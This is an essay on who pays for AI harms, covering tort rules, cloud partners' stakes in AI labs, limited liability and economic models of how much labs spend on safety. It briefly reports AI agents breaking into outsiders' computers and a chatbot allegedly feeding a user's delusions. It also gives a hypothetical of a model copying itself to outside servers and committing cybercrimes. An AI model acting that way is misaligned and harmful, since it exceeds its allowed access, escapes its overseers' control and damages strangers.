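# Who bears liability for AI harms: cloud companies, AI labs and incentives for safety

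## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The law of liability for AI harms determines who must pay when an AI system injures a person, damages property or causes financial loss. In the United States, most of it is ordinary tort law, which covers wrongs between private parties. Courts developed tort law in cases about carts, boilers and cars, long before language models existed. It is hard to apply to AI partly because so many companies are involved in a single system. An AI lab, meaning a company that develops advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, usually rents its computers from a much larger firm. That firm, the lab's cloud partner, often also owns shares in the lab and resells its models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. The lab is still a separate company with its own assets and debts.

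### From the lab to the stranger

Suppose a lab trains a model on its cloud partner's machines. The cloud partner, which owns about a seventh of the lab, sells access to the model through its online marketplace. A dental supplies wholesaler buys access and sets the model up as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to chase unpaid invoices. While looking for a debtor's address, the agent breaks into the computers of a clinic that has never dealt with the wholesaler. It wipes the appointment records, costing the clinic $100,000.

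The links in this chain exist in practice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and that Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock platform. There is also a real example of the injured stranger, though the harm was minor. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and the agent he sent to find one allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer.

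The clinic cannot sue the agent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or pay damages, and the victim has to trace the harm to a human being or a company. This rule may cost victims money, because jurors who cannot blame the AI may blame the victim instead. A victim's share of fault reduces what the victim can collect, and in some states reduces it to nothing. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors on short written cases, and 36 percent of them put some of the blame on the AI system itself. When told that the law does not allow this, they had to reassign that blame. In 27 to 73 percent of those cases, depending on the measure, they assigned some of it to the victim or the person using the AI. The participants were online volunteers reading a paragraph, so jurors who have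 sat through a trial may decide differently.

That leaves the wholesaler, the lab and the cloud partner. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects to the common habit of looking for a single culprit, since tort law has long had ways of dividing a loss. Say a jury finds the wholesaler 70 percent at fault for the clinic's $100,000 loss, the lab 29 percent and the cloud partner 1 percent, and the wholesaler has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the clinic collects $30,000 and absorbs the rest. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the full $100,000 from any of the three, even the cloud partner, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Many states compromise by making a defendant owe the whole sum only if its own share of the fault passes a threshold, commonly 50 or 51 percent, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The clinic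 would still collect only $30,000 under that rule, because the only defendant over the threshold is the bankrupt wholesaler.

All this assumes that the clinic can find out what happened. Srinivasan (2026) points out that the usual legal picture has one developer, one deployer and one user, but businesses already combine agents from several providers. She wants lawmakers to require systems that make these agents' actions traceable.

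The companies can also shift the cost among themselves by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. For instance, the cloud partner might have promised to cover the wholesaler's losses from certain lawsuits over the model and obtained a similar promise from the lab. As Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* observes, such clauses are less useful to third-party victims, who have no contract with anyone in the chain and must generally rely on negligence claims. An indemnity is also worth little if the company that gave it can't pay. If the lab is broke, the cloud partner has to bear whatever share of the damages a court assigned it.

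In practice plaintiffs have mostly gone after the developers. The defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four organizations brought in November over AI agents that broke into outsiders' systems, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google is there as a developer of AI models. Amazon and Microsoft are not there at all. (The plaintiffs want a court order, not damages, so the suit would not pay any victim.)

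### What the payment is for

Making a company pay damages compensates the victim, so the clinic gets its $100,000 back. It also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report on AI agents, calls tort liability the "stick" because it serves both purposes. A taxpayer-financed fund could compensate the clinic in full but leave the lab as careless as before. Compensation requires only that somebody pays, whereas deterrence requires that whoever pays could have prevented the harm or pushed others to prevent it. This difference is central to much of the argument about cloud partners, since a wealthy firm can obviously compensate victims, but it is much less obvious that making it pay would improve safety.

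Most American accident cases are decided under negligence law, which makes defendants liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The clinic would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached it, that the clinic suffered a real loss, and that the breach caused that loss and was closely enough connected to it. To win against the lab, the clinic might have to prove that a careful developer would have tested the model for unprompted break-ins and that such a test would have caught this one.

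Under strict liability, a defendant who causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. American courts apply this rule to only a few activities. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a standard account of the economics, gives keeping wild animals, blasting and transporting nuclear materials as examples. Most of these activities are dangerous even when people do them carefully. Advanced AI arguably is too, but the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

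So the clinic probably has to prove carelessness, in an industry that is still working out what careful practice is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law is adequate, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. The problem may be smaller than it looks, because a court can infer fault without examining the software if, for example, a driverless car runs a red light, notes Anat Lior, another law professor interviewed by Axios.

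Product liability is the third route. In most American states, a company is strictly liable for losses caused by defects in its products, although, as Shavell remarks, the definition of a defect brings back an element of negligence. For example, *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm FKKS, explains that a court deciding whether an agent's design was defective will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer considered the risks of letting the system act alone. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

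Europe leans further towards product liability. From December 2026, a revised EU directive will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. The EU did not adopt a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) interprets both texts as an admission that injured people are at a disadvantage on evidence.

### Customers and strangers

The clinic never chose to deal with the lab, which is crucial for deterrence, as an example from Shavell shows. A product costs 10 to make, and without precautions each unit causes expected accident losses of 9. Precautions costing 2 reduce those losses to 3.

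When the buyers are the people who get hurt, and they know the risks, the market makes firms careful even without liability. Suppose a careless firm charges 10 and its customers expect to lose 9, while a careful firm charges 12 and its customers expect to lose 3. Buyers choose the careful firm because its total cost to them is 15 rather than 19. If strangers get hurt instead, buyers compare only the prices and choose the careless firm. Then only liability, or some other outside pressure, gives a firm a reason to spend the extra 2 on care.

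In the same example, negligence and strict liability both make it worth the firm's while to take precautions. Under negligence, though, a careful firm owes nothing for the remaining 3 in harm, which the strangers bear. The firm therefore charges 12 instead of 15 and sells more of the product than it would if the price covered all the harm. This uncompensated harm is the main concern if AI carries serious risk even when firms are careful.

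Being a customer helps people only if they can judge what they are buying. Shavell expects businesses that buy in bulk to know the risks fairly well, but expects that ordinary consumers often won't, especially when products are complicated. A company that deploys an AI agent can ask for test results and negotiate an indemnity. A person using a chatbot is, in practice, in a position much closer to the clinic's.

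OpenAI faces two lawsuits over the same deaths, one on behalf of a ChatGPT user and one on behalf of a victim who had never used it. In August 2025, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's belief that she was spying on him. Soelberg had used ChatGPT for months, and his own estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that both suits plead negligence and strict liability, and that a judge had declined to make the federal case wait for the state case.

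The Adams estate also sued Microsoft, in the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name the company. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The claim rests on Microsoft's own alleged conduct, as owning part of OpenAI would not have been enough to make it liable.

### Owning, lending and supplying

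The reason is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. A court judgment against a lab is one of those debts. If the lab cannot pay all of it, the victim cannot collect the rest from the shareholders, however rich they are.

Limited liability protects a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary just as it protects someone with ten shares, but a victim can get around it more easily when the shareholder is a parent. A parent controls its subsidiary, normally because it holds most of the votes and picks the directors. If it uses that control to run the business badly, a victim may be able to sue it for its own carelessness. A victim can also ask for veil piercing, a court order that makes shareholders answer for their company's debts, though courts grant it mainly where the owners have abused the corporate form. A victim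 has much weaker grounds for either claim against a minority investor that collects its gains and leaves management alone.

Most cloud partners are minority investors in AI labs and suppliers to them, not parent companies. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon was due to hold 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) adds that these holdings carry a share of the profits but generally no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which it offered its shares to the public, gives 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote to a company that its founders own. With its own Gemini models, however, Google is the developer, so there is no separate lab between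 it and the victim.

A cloud partner can own shares in a lab, lend to it, supply it or resell its model, and each role carries different risks. A shareholder's potential gain is unlimited, but shareholders are paid last if the lab fails. A lender is owed a fixed amount and is paid before shareholders. If the loan is secured, meaning that the lender can seize particular assets, the lender is usually paid before accident victims too. A supplier can generally keep what the lab has already paid it, even if the lab's model later causes harm. None of these roles alone makes a firm liable for the lab's wrongs, but reselling the model comes closest because product liability can apply to sellers as well as makers.

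Amazon does all four with Anthropic. Part of its investment is still in notes, which are loans it can swap for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. The shares went on sale at $83, so the right to swap is worth far more than the right to repayment. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon's claim as a lender would offset little of its loss.

### When the bill is bigger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagined someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they cannot lose more than that. Similarly, a lab with $20 billion of assets that causes $100 billion of harm will pay at most $20 billion, and the victims will bear the other $80 billion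 unless somebody else owes it.

A small AI company may be unable to pay even for harm that falls short of a catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem acute among young companies that sell legal help from AI, because they have so little money. The worry with the big labs is that they could cause a disaster too large for even them to cover. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses Hurricane Katrina, at about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, at about $16 trillion for the United States alone, as yardsticks for what an AI disaster might cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. If a lab can't cover the harm it causes, tort law fails both to compensate the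 victims fully and to give the lab enough reason to be careful.

The cloud partner has earned money from renting out computers and reselling the model, and its shares in the lab may have multiplied in value. If a judgment then bankrupts the lab, the partner loses the value of those shares and a large customer, but it does not owe the $80 billion unless a court finds that it did something wrong itself. The question is whether being able to profit from a lab without owing the lab's damages reduces what labs and their backers spend on safety.

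One view is that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs weaken incentives for safety, because firms that finance a lab and profit from it would insist on more care if they had to pay what the lab could not. The opposing view is that the partnerships are not the main problem. On this view, Amazon and Google already have a great deal to lose, since their Anthropic stakes were worth over $300 billion at the offering price (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), and the worst harms would bankrupt them too.

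## The case that partnerships shield the large firms

A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for will spend too little on safety, even if its managers are perfectly rational and the courts never make a mistake. The case against the partnerships extends this argument to an AI lab with a much richer cloud partner that shares the lab's profits but not its liabilities. Economists and lawyers worked out most of the reasoning in the 1980s and 1990s, with oil tankers and nuclear power stations in mind.

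### What a lab would spend on care

J. S. Summers analysed the decision in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), for a company that has no insurance and cares only about its average result. Shavell treated it more generally three years later, allowing for insurance and for companies that dislike risk. Call the company's spending on care x. More care makes an accident less likely, so the probability p(x) falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h, and the company has assets A. Under strict liability the company owes h after any accident, but it can't lose more than A. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the problem compactly. The company chooses x to minimise

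x + p(x) × min(h, A)

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the two. As soon as the harm is bigger than the assets, its exact size stops mattering to the company. A lab with $20 billion would make the same choice whether the disaster it risked would cost $21 billion or $21 trillion.

Now take the hypothetical lab with $20 billion of assets that may cause $100 billion of harm, and suppose that its chance of causing the disaster is

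p(x) = 0.10 exp(−x/50)

with x in millions of dollars. If the lab spends nothing, the chance is 10 percent, and roughly every $35 million of care halves it. The curve is made up. Nobody knows how much safety a real lab gets for its money, but this curve keeps the arithmetic short.

Let L stand for what the lab can lose, in millions of dollars: the whole harm if it can pay for it, and otherwise its assets. One more million of care lowers the probability by p(x)/50, which saves the lab p(x) × L/50 in expected damages. The lab keeps spending while that saving exceeds a million. It stops when p(x) × L/50 = 1, in other words when the probability has fallen to 50/L. Setting 0.10 exp(−x/50) equal to 50/L and solving for x gives

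x = 50 ln(L/500)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A lab that could pay the whole $100 billion has L = 100,000. It spends 50 × ln 200, about $265 million, on care, and the chance of disaster falls to 50/100,000, or 0.05 percent. Shavell calls this the efficient level of care because it minimises the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. A lab with $20 billion spends 50 × ln 40, about $184 million, and the chance is 0.25 percent. A lab with $1 billion spends 50 × ln 2, about $35 million, and the chance is 5 percent. A lab with $500 million or less spends nothing, because the first million spent on care would reduce its expected liability by no more than a million.

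| What the lab can lose | Care it chooses | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $265 million | 0.05% | $50 million | none |
| $20 billion | $184 million | 0.25% | $250 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $35 million | 5% | $5 billion | $4.95 billion |
| $500 million | nothing | 10% | $10 billion | $9.95 billion |

The lab with $20 billion expects to pay $50 million in damages, the same as the lab that could pay in full, but it spends $80 million less on care. That saving leaves strangers with $200 million of expected harm that nobody will compensate them for.

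In this example a lab with a fifth of the assets runs five times the risk. That tidy relationship comes from the made-up curve, and a different curve would give different numbers. Shavell's general result doesn't depend on it. Any company that is indifferent to risk will take too little care under strict liability if its assets fall short of the harm, provided that care lowers the chance of an accident with diminishing returns. (A company that dislikes risk might spend more.)

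Limited assets also affect whether the lab builds the model at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant which could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most the utility can lose is its own $100 million. The lab with $20 billion counts $184 million for care and $50 million for the damages it expects to pay, a total of $234 million. But the expected harm is $250 million, so the full cost is $434 million. The lab will therefore build a model that brings in $300 million, even though the world would be better off without it.

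### Why negligence law helps, up to a point

Negligence law, the usual rule in American accident cases, can make a company with limited assets take more care than strict liability would. Suppose the courts set the standard of due care at $265 million. A lab that meets the standard owes nothing if a disaster still happens, so its total cost is $265 million. A lab that falls short is treated as it would be under strict liability, so it will spend 50 ln(A/500) on care and expect to pay another $50 million in damages.

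For the lab with $20 billion, falling short costs $234 million. That is about $30 million cheaper than complying, so the lab spends $184 million and accepts a 1 in 400 chance of losing everything. For a lab with $40 billion, falling short costs $269 million, and it complies. The two options cost the same when

50 ln(A/500) + 50 = 50 ln(h/500)

Dividing by 50 and rearranging gives ln(h/A) = 1, so A = h/e, where e is about 2.718. When h is $100 billion, the lab complies only if it has more than about $36.8 billion.

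The threshold is far below $100 billion because, under negligence, the last million dollars of care needed to meet the standard removes the damages altogether, whereas under strict liability another million only makes them slightly less likely. A lab therefore gains enough from meeting the standard to comply even when it could pay for less than half of the disaster. A lab just below the threshold spends $215 million on care, and a lab just above it spends $265 million.

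A lower standard can therefore produce more care. The lab with $20 billion would spend only $184 million on care if courts required $265 million, but it would meet a $230 million standard because falling short would cost it $234 million. The chance of disaster would then drop to 0.10 percent. Real courts would struggle to set a standard this precisely.

So negligence law weakens the case against the partnerships when the lab is fairly rich compared with the harm it might do. It does not weaken that case for the largest disasters, because the threshold rises with the harm. For a $16 trillion disaster, Friedman's yardstick for a pandemic, the same curve gives a threshold of about $5.9 trillion.

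Every dollar the lab spends on care is a dollar that victims can no longer collect, but all these calculations treat the $20 billion as unaffected by that spending. Shavell mentions this effect in a footnote, where he also faults Summers for missing it, but leaves it out of his analysis because he considers it unimportant. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, included it and found that a company under strict liability may take too much care as well as too little.

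Miceli and Segerson explain that if an accident would bankrupt a company, the company would lose any money it had saved by taking less care. Each dollar it spends on care therefore has an expected cost of only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of the accident. If that probability is 50%, a dollar of safety equipment has an expected cost of 50 cents.

For the lab with $20 billion, the discount is a quarter of one percent. The lab also has slightly less left to lose, and the two effects almost cancel, so it spends $184.1 million on safety instead of $184.4 million. With $1 billion, it would spend $35.4 million instead of $34.7 million. Beard is right about the theory, but the effect won't make labs careful unless disasters are far more likely than in this example.

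Writers on AI have since applied the basic model to the labs. Friedman argues that labs underinvest in safety partly because their liability stops at what they can pay. He thinks competition makes this worse because a lab that moves chips and money from building better models to safety may fall behind its rivals. Trout and Gabriel Weil had both presented the problem of judgment-proof labs as the main distortion of the industry's incentives, but in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout ranks other pressures above it.

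### A rich company behind a poorer one

Suppose a cloud company with several hundred billion dollars of assets built the model itself, as Google does with Gemini. It could pay the $100 billion, so it would spend $265 million on care. If it instead bought shares in a separate lab with $20 billion and left the work to that lab, the lab would spend $184 million under either liability rule, and the chance of disaster would be five times as high. This would be true even if the lab built the same model and ran it on the same computers, because a court could reach less money.

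In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) blame limited liability for this. They begin with a company that has one shareholder, such as a large corporation's subsidiary, and assume that the shareholder could afford to pay any damages. Limited liability then gives the shareholder a reason to have the company spend too little on precautions. It also makes hazardous industries too attractive, because a business can be worth owning even if it does society more harm than good. They say that small firms that survive only because their shareholders don't have to pay damages are "effectively being subsidized by their tort victims". In the example, the subsidy is the $200 million of expected harm that the victims bear.

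Hansmann and Kraakman also ask whether such a company will be too big or too small. A taxi firm may stay too small, because every extra cab is one more asset that the victims of its other cabs can seize. But a company may grow too large if it has a small chance of causing damage far beyond its value, and that chance rises faster than its output. Their example is the Bhopal disaster, in which gas leaked from a pesticide plant in India. An AI lab could well grow too large for the same reason, if running more copies of a model in more places raises the risk disproportionately.

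Unlike a parent company, a cloud partner with a seventh of the shares can't dictate what the lab spends on precautions, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to partnerships. But the partner's other assets are just as well protected from claims by people the lab harms.

How much damage the arrangement does depends on what would have happened without it. If the cloud company would otherwise have built the model itself, the separation cut spending on care from $265 million to $184 million. If the lab would otherwise have gone ahead alone with $1 billion, the partner's money raised spending on care from $35 million to $184 million and made a disaster twenty times less likely. An opponent of the partnerships can reply that a lab with $1 billion could never have trained so dangerous a model. That seems plausible for the most advanced models, which take enormous computing power, but less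 so for anything a small company can build on top of them.

Debt makes the problem worse, as Hansmann and Kraakman point out, because secured lenders are paid before accident victims. Suppose the lab's cloud partner lent it half of its $20 billion, secured by the lab's property. After a disaster, the partner would take its $10 billion first, leaving only the other $10 billion at stake. The lab would therefore spend about $150 million on care, and the chance of disaster would double to 0.5 percent.

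A cloud partner can also reduce what victims recover from a bankrupt lab, because accident victims and other unsecured creditors share whatever the secured lenders leave. Many labs have made compute commitments, which are contractual promises to buy computing capacity, often whether or not they use it. Suppose the lab owes its victims $100 billion and its cloud partner $25 billion under such a commitment, and the court accepts both claims in full. They share the remaining $20 billion in proportion to their claims, so the victims get $16 billion and the partner gets $4 billion. In practice, a court might accept much less than $25 billion, since the partner could rent the same computers to somebody else.

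Companies separated profit from risk long before AI. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a press report that Shell, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, planned to have independent contractors carry its crude oil to avoid liability for spills. They also quote Philip Morris, the tobacco company, as saying it created a holding company to insulate each of its businesses from the others' liabilities. A cloud partner resembles Shell in that another company does the dangerous work, but Shell planned to pay its contractors, whereas the labs pay their cloud partners. Amazon and Microsoft probably didn't create the labs as a shield, but a victim's chance of being paid doesn't depend on why the companies are separate.

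Hansmann and Kraakman proposed making each shareholder liable for a share of the unpaid damages. They argued that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it, but they did not claim to have proved that their proposal would be better overall.

### Renting everything

*The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) argues that a business can escape liability by having one company do the risky work and another own everything valuable. This works because courts can collect a money judgment only from property that the debtor owns. LoPucki compares it to poker in which players can win the pot without putting in any chips.

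In one of his examples, Operations, Inc. sells products on credit, so its customers owe it money. It sells those debts to its subsidiary, Finance, Inc., which borrows from a bank to pay for them. Operations keeps only the cash it needs and passes the rest to its shareholders. If a defective product then injures somebody, the victim can seize Operations' shares in Finance. But the bank has first claim on everything Finance owns, so the victim may get nothing even though the business is doing well.

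LoPucki's most extreme case is an imaginary company he calls "Zero-Asset Exxon", which sells all its property to outside investors, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and leases everything back. It keeps operating with the same equipment, but the victims of an oil spill could collect almost nothing. LoPucki distinguishes this "hard" judgment proofing from the "soft" kind, where victims can reach substantial assets that still don't cover the judgment. The lab with $20 billion is an example of the soft kind.

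LoPucki thought that computers had made the record-keeping behind such schemes so cheap that they would spread until businesses could no longer be held liable. Thirty years later, plaintiffs still sue large companies and expect to collect, so the prediction was at best premature. LoPucki observed that the largest businesses mostly paid what they owed, for reasons that included cost, reputation and custom. He has not softened his view since. *Against Limited Liability* repeats a doubtful estimate that the risks which limited liability shifts onto others cost the economy 20 percent of GDP. Still, the mechanism he described is sound, even if few companies have made full use of it.

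Part of this argument applies to AI labs. Training and running advanced models takes huge numbers of chips. A court could have a lab's own chips sold to pay the lab's victims, but not chips that the lab rents from its cloud partner. The partner's investment in the lab may also return to it as payment for computing. If a lab raises $10 billion from its partner and spends it all on the partner's machines, none of that money is left for victims. The partner gets the $10 billion back, minus the cost of running the machines, and keeps its shares in the lab.

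A lab's remaining assets may be worth little after a disaster. Trout notes that the smaller labs' assets are mostly algorithms, brand and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and staff, who can leave. Many of these staff work in California, which does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trout thinks a lab that owns its chips would find it easier to pay damages, and gives Elon Musk's xAI as a possible example. Establishing how much labs actually own and owe would require their accounts.

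Victims may not sue a company that has too few assets. Miceli and Segerson add legal costs to the basic model and find that a company takes no care at all when its assets are smaller than the two sides' combined trial costs, because nobody would gain by suing it. That could describe a small firm that deploys an AI agent better than it describes a leading lab.

### What the cloud partner would want

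The same model gives a more mixed result for the partner than the word "shield" suggests. Suppose the partner owns a seventh of a lab with $20 billion in assets and has no other dealings with it. The partner bears a seventh of the cost of care, and a disaster would cost it a seventh of the lab's assets, about $2.9 billion. Because both shares are the same, the partner would want the lab to spend $184 million, the same amount the lab would choose by itself. The partner's other wealth makes no difference because it is not at risk.

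Suppose the partner also makes money by renting computers to the lab and reselling its models. The lab is considering a new model that would bring it $200 million after paying for computing. The lab would turn the project down on its own, because care and expected damages would cost it $234 million. But the partner would make $50 million from the extra computing and resale. It can cut the lab's computing bill by $40 million, which makes the model worth building for the lab, and still keep $10 million. Together the two companies gain $250 million from a model whose full cost, including the harm to strangers, is $434 million. A partner with such income can therefore have a reason to encourage a project that even an undercapitalised lab would refuse.

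The partner's future income, however, gives it a reason to want the lab to be careful. If it expects to earn another $3 billion from the lab in later years, a disaster would cost it that income as well as its shares. It would then want the lab to spend about $220 million on care, which is more than the lab would choose but less than the $265 million that a company facing the full bill would spend. The argument against the partnerships is therefore strongest where the partner collects most of its money early and could easily replace the lab as a customer, and much weaker where it is counting on many more years of business.

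Any of this affects safety only if the partner can influence the lab. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this influence is considerable. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited the power of ordinary shareholders so that their boards could put the mission before profit. According to the chapter, this overlooked "superstakeholders", the people and companies that the labs can't do without and that also have a stake in their future profits. They include employees with shares and Microsoft, which the chapter describes as OpenAI's "investor-supplier". Because superstakeholders profit when the lab does, they push it towards profit, regardless of its charter.

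The chapter's main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for jobs at Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. This is good evidence that a lab's board may be unable to defy its staff and its main supplier together, but weaker evidence that Microsoft made OpenAI less careful. The employees' threat may have mattered more than anything Microsoft wanted, and Microsoft may have wanted Altman back without asking for fewer safety tests. The Adams estate's allegations about Microsoft's part in releasing ChatGPT would be more direct evidence, if the estate can prove them.

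## The case that partnerships are not the main problem

There are two reasons to doubt that the partnerships do much damage. First, limited liability protects a cloud partner less than it seems to. The partner loses an enormous investment if the lab collapses, so it already wants the lab to be careful. Second, competition and overconfidence lead labs to spend too little on safety whoever owns them, and the worst disasters would bankrupt the cloud partner too. These reasons are partly in tension, because managers who are too rushed or overconfident to worry about a remote disaster won't worry much about losing an investment to one.

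### What an investor stands to lose

Amazon invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and its 1.92 billion shares were worth $159 billion at the price of the November 2026 share offering. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) put that at about 5.5 percent of Amazon's market value. Losing it all would hurt Amazon without threatening its survival. Google has a similar amount at stake. *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Google's parent company made a record profit of $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $28.7 billion of which did not come from its products.

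Amazon's 14.7 percent stake implies that investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1.1 trillion. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, which shareholders would lose if a disaster put the company out of business. The simple model of care leaves this out because it assumes that a company can lose only its present assets. Trout considers this a serious gap and cites work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who count lost future profits among the owners' losses in a bankruptcy.

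If the lab with $20 billion of assets had shares worth $100 billion, and the disaster would make them worthless, its owners would have $100 billion to lose. They would then want the lab to spend $265 million on care, the same amount as a company that could pay for all the harm. This would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.25 percent to 0.05 percent. A cloud partner with a seventh of the shares would want the lab to spend the same amount. A valuable stake can therefore make up for thin capital as a deterrent, but the victims could still collect only $20 billion. They would get more if the business survived and a bankruptcy court gave it to them, and the old owners would lose just as much.

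Even as a deterrent, it works only for harm up to about the value of the lab. Suppose delaying a new model would cut the chance of a ruinous disaster from 0.25 percent to 0.05 percent, but would cost Anthropic 1 percent of its value as customers went to rivals. At the offering price, the extra safety is worth about $320 million to Amazon and the delay costs it about $1.6 billion, so Amazon would rather not wait. If the disaster would do $100 billion of harm, that is a reasonable choice, because the delay prevents only $200 million of expected harm. If the disaster would do $16 trillion of harm, the delay is well worth it, because it prevents $32 billion of expected harm and costs Anthropic's shareholders about $11 billion in total, but Amazon would still be better off without the delay.

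The investor must also be able to act on its worries. According to Technopolis News, Amazon's and Google's shares turn into voting shares only when the two companies sell them. So Amazon can sell its shares if it dislikes how Anthropic manages risk, but it can't vote for a change. It can still raise concerns, and The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reports that its chief executive did so. But such concerns may not be about strangers' safety, and raising them doesn't necessarily change what a lab does.

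### Pressure from customers

Customers give labs another reason to be careful. Language models sometimes produce made-up facts, and Trout points out that this unreliability slows their adoption in areas such as finance, where mistakes are expensive. A lab that fixed the problem would win business, so labs need little legal pressure to work on it.

In Trout's example of harm to strangers, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anybody shuts it down. No customer was using the model, and few customers would have paid extra to prevent this. Pressure from customers protects strangers mainly when the same fault also endangers customers. The two lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother allege such a fault.

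A disaster that hurts only strangers can still drive a lab's customers away, but this threat is not a full substitute for liability because the damage to reputation rarely stops at the company responsible. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. An AI lab that cuts corners keeps all the money it saves, while its rivals share the damage to the industry's reputation. Reputation could replace liability only if the public could tell a careful lab from a careless one before a disaster.

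### The classic defence of limited liability

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) argues that limited liability also does a lot of good. If shareholders could lose everything they owned, they would have to watch the managers closely. They would also have to watch each other, because the richer your fellow shareholders are, the less likely a court is to come to you for the money. Limited liability makes the other shareholders' wealth irrelevant.

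Limited liability also makes shares easy to trade. Without it, a share would be worth less to a rich buyer, who has more to lose, than to a poor one, so there would be no single market price. Takeovers would be harder too, because the buyer is usually richer than the sellers, and managers who don't fear a takeover have less reason to run the company well. Finally, limited liability lets people spread their money. Someone who owns a little of a hundred companies loses little if one fails, but with unlimited liability any of the hundred could cost them their house. Companies whose shareholders have spread their risks can take on uncertain projects, such as new products, that are worthwhile on average.

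Lenders accept the risk that a company may not repay them, and they charge a higher interest rate for it. A clinic that an AI agent breaks into has no chance to charge the lab for the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel call this "a real cost of limited liability", but they think insurance reduces it. Managers depend on one company for their jobs, so they want it to have enough insurance to survive a lawsuit, and the insurer charges more if the company is dangerous. Easterbrook and Fischel also list exceptions, which fit an AI catastrophe fairly well. A company that faces extremely large losses may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy than to insure. Policies exclude very large losses, and insurers may refuse risks that could hit many policyholders at once.

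Easterbrook and Fischel also rely on the fact that limited liability has survived. Banks often make the owners of small companies guarantee loans personally, and lenders to large companies could ask for the same protection if they wanted it. The survival of limited liability is therefore good evidence that it suits lenders, but it isn't evidence about accident victims, who can't ask for a guarantee before they are harmed. A law and economics encyclopedia on FindLaw makes the same distinction, treating the case of lenders as generally agreed and that of accident victims as much more complex.

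The defence is weaker still when the shareholder is a company. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that making a parent company pay for its subsidiary does not put any individual's personal assets at risk, because the parent's own shareholders keep their limited liability. If Amazon had to pay some of Anthropic's damages, a pensioner with ten Amazon shares could still lose only those shares. But Easterbrook and Fischel were writing about parents that control their subsidiaries, and Amazon is a minority investor. Their point about trading also still partly holds, because a lab's shares would be worth less to a wealthy company than to other buyers.

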